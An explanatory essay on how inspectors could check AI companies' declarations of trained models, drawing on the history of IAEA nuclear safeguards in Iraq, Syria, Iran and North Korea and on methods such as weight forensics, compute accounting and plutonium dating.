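# Correctness and completeness of declarations in AI model forensics

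## What is the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one?

In arms control and in proposed international agreements on AI, a declaration is a party's statement of what it holds or has done, given to an inspector to check. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require.

Suppose an AI company has agreed to declare every large model it trains. It declares three, and accurately states each one's size, the date its training ended and the amount of computing used to train it. The company has also secretly trained a fourth large model. Its declaration is correct because every statement in it is true, but incomplete because it omits the fourth model. An inspector who checks the declaration line by line will find no errors.

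A second company has also trained four models. It lists all four but understates the computing used to train the largest by a factor of ten, so its declaration is complete but incorrect. Neither property depends on intent. A declaration is incorrect whether a false entry is a lie or a clerical error, and incomplete whether a missing model was hidden or forgotten.

An agreement might require a declaration to end with the words "these are all our models". That sentence would make the first company's incomplete declaration false, but the inspector would still need different information to check completeness. The inspector can check the three entries by comparing each with something the company has provided, whereas checking the closing sentence requires information about things the company has not provided.

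The two terms come from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn nuclear material to weapons. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, described both in *The IAEA Safeguards System Moves into the 21st Century*, a supplement to the IAEA Bulletin (1999). Checks on correctness confirm that a state's stocks and flows of nuclear material match its declaration. Checks on completeness confirm that there is no indication of material or activities that the state should have declared but did not. The agency strengthened these checks after it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Finding no indication of undeclared material or activities does not prove that there are none, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) says that absolute assurance is impossible and sets "credible" assurance as the goal.

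### What weights are, and what they leave out

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another along connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer feeds the network examples from a very large dataset, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A training run carries out this process on a cluster, a large group of specialised chips working together, and produces a file of weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of such files, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, which is why anyone who obtains them can reuse or modify the model.

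Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose systemic risk, and the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the safety report.

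Rules count operations because the size of a training run has been a rough guide to what a model can do. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap training runs on the ground that, as of mid-2025, more general and capable models took correspondingly larger runs. Size is becoming a less reliable guide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through chips, relays the argument that developers can now produce strong reasoning models with a fraction of the computing their predecessors needed, which would make a fixed threshold obsolete.

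*Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for tamper-proof training records, notes that outsiders get the parameters, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the ability to run the model when a developer releases only the weights. They do not get the training data, the training procedure or the hyperparameters (the settings the developer chose for the run).

The weights do not record how much compute was used to train them. Training compute depends on both the architecture and the training data, and the inspector has only the architecture. If a developer trains two networks with the same architecture but uses ten times as much text for the second, the second takes roughly ten times as many operations, yet the two files are the same length.

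The inspector has to infer anything else they want to know about a model's past. This work is called weight forensics, and it uses a model's finished weights, or its behaviour when run, to infer how a developer made it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the typical questions as which model this is and how it has been modified since its release. Researchers have reconstructed a family tree of models from weights alone. The same survey covers watermarks, which are identifying marks built into a model, and proofs of training, which are evidence that a developer followed a particular process. Both require the developer to add or record something, and a developer that means to hide a model has no reason to do so for that model.

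### Unreleased models and undeclared models

An unreleased model is one whose weights outsiders do not have. An undeclared model is one that a party did not declare although the rules required it to. The two are easy to confuse because a secret model is usually both. But a company can keep a model's weights from the public and still declare the model to an inspector in confidence, or it can publish the weights and never file the required declaration.

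*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a case from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above a regulatory threshold and never deploys it. The developer then trains a "student" model on the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation, and gets a marketable product below the threshold. The teacher is unreleased, but whether it is undeclared depends on the rule. A declaration that omits the teacher is incomplete if the rule covers every training run above the threshold, but complete if the rule covers only models that go on the market. The IAEA glossary similarly defines nuclear material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it.

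Testing a company's public products cannot show that its declaration is complete either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, points out that such tests would miss large non-public deployments, such as disinformation farms or unsafe internal research.

### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues also give the most useful breakdown of the problem for AI, based on an IAEA framework. They count uses of computing power instead of models. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, listing a model as the product of one of those uses. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The inspector has four things to verify.

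| Part | What the inspector verifies | How a party could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The party describes its declared uses of computing accurately | It reports a tenth of the FLOP that a model really took |
| 1.B | The declared uses obey the rules | It openly declares a model trained on prohibited biological data |
| 2.A | Known clusters have no undeclared uses | It trains a fourth model on a cluster that the inspector knows about |
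| 2.B | No undeclared clusters exist | It trains the fourth model in a data centre that the inspector has never heard of |

Part 1.A covers correctness, and Parts 2.A and 2.B together cover completeness. Part 1.B covers neither, because a party can make a correct and complete declaration and still have broken the rules, perhaps hoping that the inspector will overlook a missing approval.

If all declared uses obey the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses obey the rules. Baker and colleagues note one gap in this scheme. A party could split a violation between declared and undeclared uses and stay below the threshold for each, so they suggest setting those two thresholds lower than the threshold for the whole.

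They also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a party that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose an inspector would catch a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A with a probability of 95%, but a violation of 2.B with a probability of only 20%. A determined violator would then violate 2.B. Better examination of declared models would raise the detection probabilities that are already high, but not the 20% for 2.B.

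Other researchers now use the breakdown to define the scope of their own work. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. They address 1.A and 2.A, and exclude the rule-checking of 1.B and the hidden clusters of 2.B.

In practice, a false entry can also hide an undeclared model. If the company in the opening case had logged the chips' time on its fourth model as answering customers' queries, its declaration would have been both incorrect and incomplete. A check on correctness could then expose the omission, but it would have to examine what the chips were doing, because the company accurately described the three models it handed over.

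Weight forensics examines the weights that a party has shown. An inspector can use them to test whether a model is what the party says it is (1.A), for instance whether a model declared as trained from scratch in fact descends from someone else's. The inspector can also run the model to see whether it has the properties that the rules demand (1.B). Forensics can't directly address 2.A or 2.B, because the inspector has neither the weights of the missing model nor any record of the chips that trained it. Compute accounting addresses those two parts by comparing the work that a party's chips could have done with the work it has declared. Whether weight forensics can ever address them indirectly, through some trace that a hidden model has left in a declared one, is an open question, and the usefulness of forensics against a party that conceals models depends on the answer.

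### Detection rates and false alarms

Any such trace would be statistical, so a test for it has to be described by two rates. The detection rate is how often the test signals when a party is hiding something, and the false-alarm rate is how often it signals when nobody is. Neither means much alone, since a test that always signals has a perfect detection rate. According to the IAEA glossary, nuclear inspectors generally keep the false-alarm rate small, such as 1%, and commonly plan their samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much assurance they want.

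Suppose an inspector carries out 1,000 inspections, 10 of which involve a party with a hidden model, using a test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The test will flag 9 of the 10 guilty cases and about 10 of the 990 innocent ones. Slightly more than half of the alarms are therefore false, even though the test is good, because hidden models are rare. With a 10% false-alarm rate, there would be 99 false alarms and 9 true ones, and the inspector would spend most of the follow-up effort on parties that had done nothing wrong.

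Some methods for finding undeclared training already have measured detection rates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of a training run in a facility's electricity use. On simulated data, the method detects at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% when the operator doesn't try to hide them. Under the most effective disguise tested, up to 73% of five-minute observations failed to reveal training, although a full day of observation still caught most of the runs. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of operator and length of observation for which it was measured.

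A test on declared weights can reveal an undeclared model only if it gives a positive result more often when such a model exists than when none does. If a company declares three models and trained a fourth entirely apart from them, the three would have come out the same without it. A positive result is then equally likely either way, and the inspector would learn nothing about whether a fourth model exists, however refined the test. A test might reveal the fourth model if it was a teacher whose outputs were used to train one of the declared three.

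## Why did nuclear inspectors stop checking only what they were shown?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires each member state without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check its nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements all follow a template the agency published as INFCIRC/153. For the first twenty years, inspectors used them almost entirely to check correctness. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found a weapons programme in Iraq that their regular inspections had missed, and the agency began to check completeness as well.

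### The audit before 1991

Safeguards worked much like a financial audit. A state sent the agency an initial report listing its nuclear material and a description of each facility that held any. Facility operators kept accounts of what arrived, what left and what remained. Inspectors visited to count and weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis, then compared the results with the accounts. Cameras recorded activity between visits.

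According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors aim to return before a state could turn missing material into a weapon, which usually means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of what a state needs for one weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for uranium weapons. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, and enrichment raises its share, to roughly 90% for weapons.

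The IAEA's conclusions covered only the material it had audited. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*, quote the annual statement for 1986, in which the agency found it reasonable to conclude that material "under Agency safeguards" had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. Plutonium that a state had never reported was not under safeguards, so the conclusion did not cover it. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reforms in the 1990s, wrote in a 2003 IAEA article that inspectors had tacitly assumed each state's initial report was complete.

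Baker lists the reasons experts give for this gap. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that most states would struggle to build a full chain of nuclear facilities without help. In addition, they believed that states would never accept far-reaching access and that no good method existed for finding hidden plants. Baker warns that the experts cite little evidence for these reasons. Intelligence agencies did not reliably detect and report Iraq's secret plants.

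### What inspectors saw and missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a declared nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Former inspectors describe the site in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It had hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Inspectors could enter only four locations: a research reactor, a second reactor that ran at almost no power, a store of fresh fuel and a small pilot plant for making fuel. They came every April and November, and between visits Iraq could use even those buildings for other work.

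Every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, largely in the buildings that inspectors did not enter. Elsewhere, Iraq extracted uranium from phosphate, built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and set up a laboratory at Al Atheer to develop the weapon. It pursued two methods of enrichment. The first used centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and Iraq sought the technology abroad. The second used calutrons, which separate isotopes with huge magnets and which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. Iraq built its calutrons almost entirely by itself.

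In April 1991, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Under it, inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without warning, demand documents and interview anyone they needed. A team of about 35 arrived in mid-May and began with the material Iraq had declared. Iraq had moved its used reactor fuel to pools on a farm to protect it from the bombing, and the inspectors went there to measure it.

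The team also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a chemical plant and which had a large electricity supply. The inspectors couldn't explain what they saw, so they took photographs. Back in Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project sorted the pictures into two piles. He said one showed a large hall where Iraq would have enriched uranium to 5%, and the other showed a smaller hall where it would have enriched the uranium further. He recognised the layout from Oak Ridge, the American site where calutrons had enriched uranium.

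On the second inspection, the team chased a half-covered truck as it left a site, while Iraqi soldiers shot at them. Their photographs showed a circular calutron magnet. When the third team arrived in July, Iraq handed over a new declaration that described Tarmiya. Inspectors also took swipe samples, wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles for a laboratory to examine, and found traces of nuclear material that did not fit Iraq's account of the building. On the sixth inspection, the team found the document that proved Iraq had been developing a weapon. A source inside Iraq had revealed where officials were temporarily keeping their papers, and the inspectors got the tip before the officials moved them again.

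Iraq's declarations grew longer as evidence accumulated. The first was a single page stating that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The agency replied that Iraq couldn't declare this because it already had a declared programme. Iraq submitted a few dozen pages in spring 1992, and by 1997 the declaration ran to several thousand. Iraq did not admit the purpose of the Al Atheer site until 1995, three years after inspectors had destroyed it.

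The audit of declared material did not expose any of this because the hidden programme had its own plants and uranium source. Counting the fuel in a declared store gives the same result whether or not there is a calutron plant at Tarmiya. According to Carlson and colleagues, the agency had no procedures for detecting a wholly undeclared programme without obvious links to declared facilities. In principle it could have requested a "special inspection" at an undeclared site, but it had no information about which site to name.

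One of the inspectors in the PNNL history thinks the agency could have found part of Iraq's programme with the rights it already had. Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges had left a trail, and published sources in the late 1980s contained clear signs of its interest. But Iraq bought little abroad for its calutrons and kept them so secret that apparently only the core group working on them knew about them. More diligent reading would have raised suspicion about the centrifuges but would not have revealed the calutron plant at Tarmiya.

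### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

The agency's 35-nation Board of Governors ruled in July 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to declare material. South Africa had just accepted a comprehensive agreement when, in September, the Board asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. Hooper describes this as the point when inspectors began routinely testing whether an initial report was complete instead of assuming it was.

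In February 1992 the Board considered proposals for finding undeclared activities. It confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to believe that the state was hiding nuclear activities. Under other proposals, states would send design information for new facilities as early as possible and report their nuclear imports and exports. A year later the agency sought a special inspection in North Korea, whose plutonium declaration did not match the inspectors' findings, but North Korea refused access.

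Hans Blix, the agency's director general, had meanwhile asked a group of outside advisers to recommend broader changes. Their work led to Programme 93+2 in December 1993. The programme was named for its starting year and its planned length of two years, which was set so that it would finish before the 1995 NPT conference. Hooper managed the programme, which divided its measures into those the agency already had the legal power to use and those it did not.

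Part I contained measures that the agency could adopt at once: closer analysis of all the information it held about a state, earlier design information, environmental sampling at declared facilities, and unannounced inspections. Part II contained measures for which new legal authority was needed or preferable. Under Part II, states would have to declare much more about their nuclear activities, and inspectors could visit nuclear-related places beyond the declared facilities.

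A committee of the Board began negotiating Part II in 1996, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The model is not binding, so each state has to conclude its own protocol and bring it into force, and some have declined. Carlson and colleagues counted 136 states with a protocol in force in 2020, including 54 of the 63 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities.

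### Where the duty to check completeness comes from

The IAEA holds that its older safeguards agreements already required it to check declarations for completeness, and that the Additional Protocol of 1997 gave it better tools for doing so. People often summarise the history differently, saying that safeguards covered only correctness until the Protocol added completeness.

The fullest defence of this view is *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* by Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013. Rockwood notes that INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. During negotiations on the template, one state proposed limiting inspections to material "reported upon by the State concerned", and the drafters rejected the idea. Rockwood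 also notes that the Board asked for checks on completeness in South Africa in 1991 and in North Korea in early 1993, before Programme 93+2 had begun and years before there was a protocol for states to sign.

Some states read the law differently, and Rockwood reports their arguments in order to rebut them. They argue that the duty to verify completeness comes only from an additional protocol, so a state without one hasn't accepted it. In their view, the Board's decisions about South Africa and North Korea applied only to those countries. They say some of the other decisions were only a chairman's summary of the discussion, which they don't regard as a formal decision. They also ask why anyone needed a protocol if the agency already had the authority.

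Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements are identical in substance, so a reading that holds for South Africa's holds for all of them. She adds that the Board regularly uses chairman's summaries for serious matters, including Romania's breach of its agreement in 1992. In her view, the older agreements already impose the duty to look for undeclared material, but they give the agency few ways to do so beyond special inspections. The Protocol was necessary because it gives the agency wider access as a matter of routine.

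A narrower objection is that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared activity but may not go looking for them. Rockwood answers that an inspector who doesn't look is unlikely to find anything. She recalls a joke that Blix told in 1995 about a man who lost his key elsewhere but searches for it under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

Rockwood spent most of her career defending the agency's position, and her article gives only her own version of the other side's case. Her opponents have one substantial fact in their favour, which is that for twenty years the agency itself acted as if its job ended with declared material. Rockwood calls this a practical choice that did not limit the agency's legal powers. The word "all", the rejected amendment and the July 1991 ruling against Iraq support her. The Board could not have found Iraq in breach for leaving material out unless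 the old agreement had required Iraq to include it.

If the opponents were right, a state with only the older agreement could stop the agency from investigating signs of undeclared activity. But winning the legal argument doesn't give inspectors any more information about what a state has left out.

### What the new tools do

Under the older agreements, states report nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. A state with an additional protocol also describes its uranium mines, its nuclear waste, its research on the fuel cycle, its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. The protocol would have required Iraq to describe the hundreds of buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered.

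A state that wants to hide a weapons programme can also lie in the wider declaration, but the lie is harder to maintain because more entries have to agree with one another and with outside evidence. Omissions also become stronger evidence of concealment. Baker gives the example of a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no nuclear material. Without a protocol, the state has no duty to report the workshop, so finding it proves little. If the state has a protocol and didn't report the workshop, finding it is strong evidence that the state is hiding something more, since states generally have no peaceful reason to keep such places secret.

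The Protocol lets inspectors visit the additional places a state has declared, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency calls this complementary access. The agency can also request access to any other location in the country to take environmental samples. If the state says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way, for instance at a neighbouring site.

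This is much less access than inspectors had in Iraq after the war. One of them complains in the PNNL history that newspapers describe the Protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access, and argues that only a country under duress, such as one that has lost a war, would agree to that. The agency also uses complementary access sparingly. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) and its accompanying summary record 134 such visits in the 75 states that then had both agreements, compared with 1,733 ordinary inspections.

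Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls, floors and equipment, which inspectors can collect with environmental swipe samples. These samples can show that someone handled uranium in a building where the state says there was none, or enriched it further than the state has declared. They work even after the equipment has gone, so they are useful against a state that cleans up before a visit. But a sample provides evidence only about the place where it was taken, so inspectors need some other reason for choosing that building.

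The agency now searches news reports, scientific papers, trade journals and commercial satellite images. It also accepts information from governments, including their intelligence services. Blix told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for hidden plants. He acknowledged that governments might have ulterior motives for offering information, but argued that the agency should examine it critically rather than refuse it.

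Baker concludes that the IAEA identifies suspect sites mainly through tips from intelligence agencies, and that it probably could not replace those tips. He finds no sign that it has a comprehensive process of its own for finding hidden plants. The negotiators of the 1970s relied on intelligence agencies to find such plants, and inspectors still do, but the IAEA now has routine ways of investigating a tip.

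Before the reforms, the agency drew its conclusions one facility at a time. It now evaluates each country as a whole, comparing everything it knows in a State Evaluation Report that its senior managers review. According to Hooper's IAEA article, the agency checks, among other things, whether the country's production, imports and stocks of nuclear material match what its declared plants would use, whether its equipment purchases fit its declared plans, and whether its research leads towards the future programme it describes. Analysts also work out every plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, and check each one.

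Suppose a country declares one small research reactor and no plans for enrichment, and the agency learns that the country has imported high-strength parts suited to centrifuges. Each facility's accounts may still balance. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares the import records with the declared programme, and the agency then asks the country to explain it.

### The broader conclusion

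At the end of this process, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. It calls this the broader conclusion and draws it only for states with a protocol. In the IAEA statement for 2006, the wording varies with the evidence.

| Agreements in force in 2006 | States | What the agency reported | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation finished | 32 | No indication of diversion, and no indication of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
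| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | 43 | No indication of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 78 | No indication of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| NPT members without the required agreement | 31 | No findings | None |

The word "declared" marks the difference between correctness and completeness. For 121 states, the agency vouched only for what they had declared. Evaluating completeness is also slow, and Baker notes that in 2021 the agency had still not finished doing so for 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

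Even the broader conclusion is not proof. Its strength depends on how likely the agency was to find signs of secret work if there had been any. Suppose that 5% of states have a secret programme, and that the agency never raises a false alarm. If its evaluation would detect half of all secret programmes, a state for which it finds nothing still has about a 2.6% chance of hiding one. That chance falls to about 0.5% if the detection rate is 90%, but at a rate of 10% it is about 4.5%, so finding nothing barely changes the initial estimate. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because nobody knows how many secret programmes the agency has missed.

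A search that finds nothing can still be informative. In 2003 the agency looked for signs that Iraq had revived its weapons programme, found none, and concluded with a high degree of confidence that it had not. Rockwood points out that this conclusion was correct. Inspectors had by far the strongest rights of access in Iraq, so finding nothing there was stronger evidence than it would have been elsewhere.

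The broader conclusion also affects how closely the agency checks declared material. A state has to separate the plutonium in used reactor fuel at a reprocessing plant before it can make a weapon from it, so the agency has less reason to hurry once it is satisfied that the state has no secret reprocessing plant. Hooper reports that the agency extended its target for detecting missing plutonium in used fuel from three months to one year for states under the new system. If the agency is wrong about the secret plant, the state has more time before inspectors notice that fuel is missing.

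### What exposed Syria and Iran

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification for lessons that might apply to AI treaties. He found that audits of declared material had worked well, with no known attempt by a state to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But without additional protocols, these agreements repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, including ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

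Syria shows how a correct statement can coexist with a hidden plant. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and several years later the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The first lead came from Israeli intelligence, and the IAEA learned of the site only after the bombing. Reactors take years to build, so construction was presumably under way in 2006. Syria is among the 78 states in the table for which the IAEA concluded that year that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. As far as anyone knows, that conclusion was correct. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA made no claim about anything Syria had not declared.

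The public lead to Iran's early secret facilities came from an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which named the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors followed up with swipe samples and found enriched uranium particles at places where Iran said it had made, used or stored centrifuge components. In its statement for 2006, the agency reported that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use, but that the agency could make no progress on whether Iran's declarations were complete.

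The later part of the Iran case is the only real test so far of the Additional Protocol against a state suspected of seeking weapons. Iran was applying the protocol when intelligence from other governments pointed the agency to at least some of three suspicious sites. Inspectors used complementary access to take samples, and the laboratory found processed uranium from all three sites, which Iran struggled to explain. The samples gave the agency evidence it could present as its own. Iran's limited cooperation kept inspectors from learning exactly what had happened at the sites, or how long ago.

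Baker says that safeguards with a protocol have had no known major failure, but also that they are "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, which limits what we can infer from their record. No state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under a protocol. Protocols may deter states from trying, states that want secret plants may avoid signing one, or a plant may be so well hidden that nobody has found it. Protocols did help the agency uncover past undeclared experiments in South Korea and Egypt, but these were small and not part of a weapons programme.

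In these cases of hidden facilities, someone outside the agency provided the first lead. The main exception is North Korea, where inspectors discovered that the declaration was false by examining the declared material themselves.

### The dispute over judging states as a whole

Evaluating each state as a whole leads the IAEA to treat states differently. By 2005 the agency had named this practice the state-level concept and planned to extend it to all countries. Analysts would study how a particular state might acquire weapons material, and inspections would concentrate on those routes. If a state had no reprocessing plant, inspectors might check its used fuel less often and spend more time at its enrichment plant.

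Russia objected in 2012, and other states shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency would make subjective or political judgements, and asked what counted as relevant information and who had authorised the secretariat to proceed without member states' approval. Rockwood was surprised by Russia's challenge because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state with no comprehensive agreement of its own and had supported the earlier reforms. She thought the secretariat had explained itself badly, but she worried more that the dispute had reopened the question of whether the agency could check completeness at all.

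Inspectors can audit a storeroom by the same rules in every country, but that method failed in Iraq. Checking whether a declaration is complete requires information from outside it, and someone has to decide which information to trust. Deciding which of a state's purchases look suspicious takes judgement, and some of the information comes from governments hostile to that state.

After two years of argument, the agency's members compromised. Carlson and colleagues report that a 2014 resolution allowed the state-level concept to continue, as long as the agency kept strictly within existing safeguards agreements and consulted each state when developing an approach for it. According to Baker, the agency had 62 such approaches by the end of 2017.

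### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

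A second war began in February 2026. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in June, after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead. Inspectors did not then get access to the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran replied that the attacks had caused the supposed breach. But The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the finding about the uranium traces came before the war and is separate from the dispute over access to the bombed sites.

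In late November 2026, the two sides still disagreed about the inspectors' return. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said a few days earlier that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief repeated on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

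Inspectors can no longer verify even the material Iran declared. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It doesn't know how much survived, although it believes one site still holds more than 200 kg. Grossi told the Board in November that he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, though he had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to rebuild its damaged plants. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that the agency's inability to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

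The same report describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

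## Can evidence from declared material expose what was left out?

North Korea is the best precedent for using declared material to detect an omission. In 1992 inspectors tested plutonium that North Korea had declared, and the results contradicted its account of how it had made the material. This suggested that the country had left some plutonium out of its declaration, but inspectors never learned how much.

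Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. By then the country had a small reactor at Yongbyon, running since 1986, and an unfinished reprocessing plant nearby that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean officials showed inspectors a little under 100 grams of plutonium, about a hundredth of the 8 kg that the IAEA estimates is needed for one weapon. They said they had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single run of the plant, called a campaign, in the spring of 1990.

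### What the samples showed

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and swiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. The operators cooperated, although they had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three discrepancies that the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and its partner laboratories then found.

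The swipes contained americium, an element that builds up in plutonium after separation and so indicates its age. The ages pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

The plutonium product also did not match the waste. Plutonium's isotopes differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so reprocessing extracts them together. The traces left in the waste should therefore have the same mix of isotopes as the product. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from its share in the product, which implied that other fuel had gone through the plant.

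The third discrepancy concerned the fuel's exposure to neutrons. Plutonium-240 forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, so its share of the plutonium rises with exposure. The IAEA calculated from the isotopes that the fuel had received more exposure than North Korea claimed. More exposure produces more plutonium per tonne of fuel, so the total should have been higher than declared.

North Korea tried to explain some of these inconsistencies. It said that in 1975 it had separated a little plutonium from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that the old waste had mixed with the new. It also said that the IAEA had ignored differences in exposure between fuel rods. Rods at the centre of a reactor can indeed receive several times the exposure of those at the edge. But North Korea produced few operating records to support its claims. According to Albright, some American and IAEA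 officials thought that its explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

### How americium dates plutonium

Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 therefore indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated.

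Suppose a freshly separated sample contains N atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium. After t years, N × 2^(−t/14.3) atoms of plutonium-241 remain, and the others have turned into americium. Dividing the second number by the first gives a ratio of 2^(t/14.3) − 1. Solving for t gives the age:

t ≈ (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + Am-241/Pu-241)

The formula leaves out the decay of the americium itself, which makes almost no difference over a few years because its half-life is about 432 years.

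As an invented example, suppose inspectors took three swipes in July 1992 and measured ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The formula gives ages of about 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9 years, so the separations took place in 1991, 1990 and 1989. A single campaign in spring 1990 should have produced the same ratio in every swipe, about 0.11. Using the half-life of 14.4 years from Steier (2013) would change the oldest age by only about a week.

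However, the three swipes in the example prove only that there were at least two separations, because the 1990 age could come from a mixture. If equal amounts of plutonium-241 from the 1989 and 1991 campaigns mixed in one glove box, the mixture would have a ratio of 0.10 and appear to date from 1990.

Sturm and Prohaska define the age of nuclear material as the time since its last chemical separation. The calculation also assumes that this separation removed all the americium, and any left behind makes the sample look too old. Contamination with old waste has the same effect, because plutonium separated in 1975 would have had a ratio of about 1.3 by 1992. These errors might explain a sample that seemed to date from 1989, but not one that seemed to date from 1991, a year after the only declared campaign.

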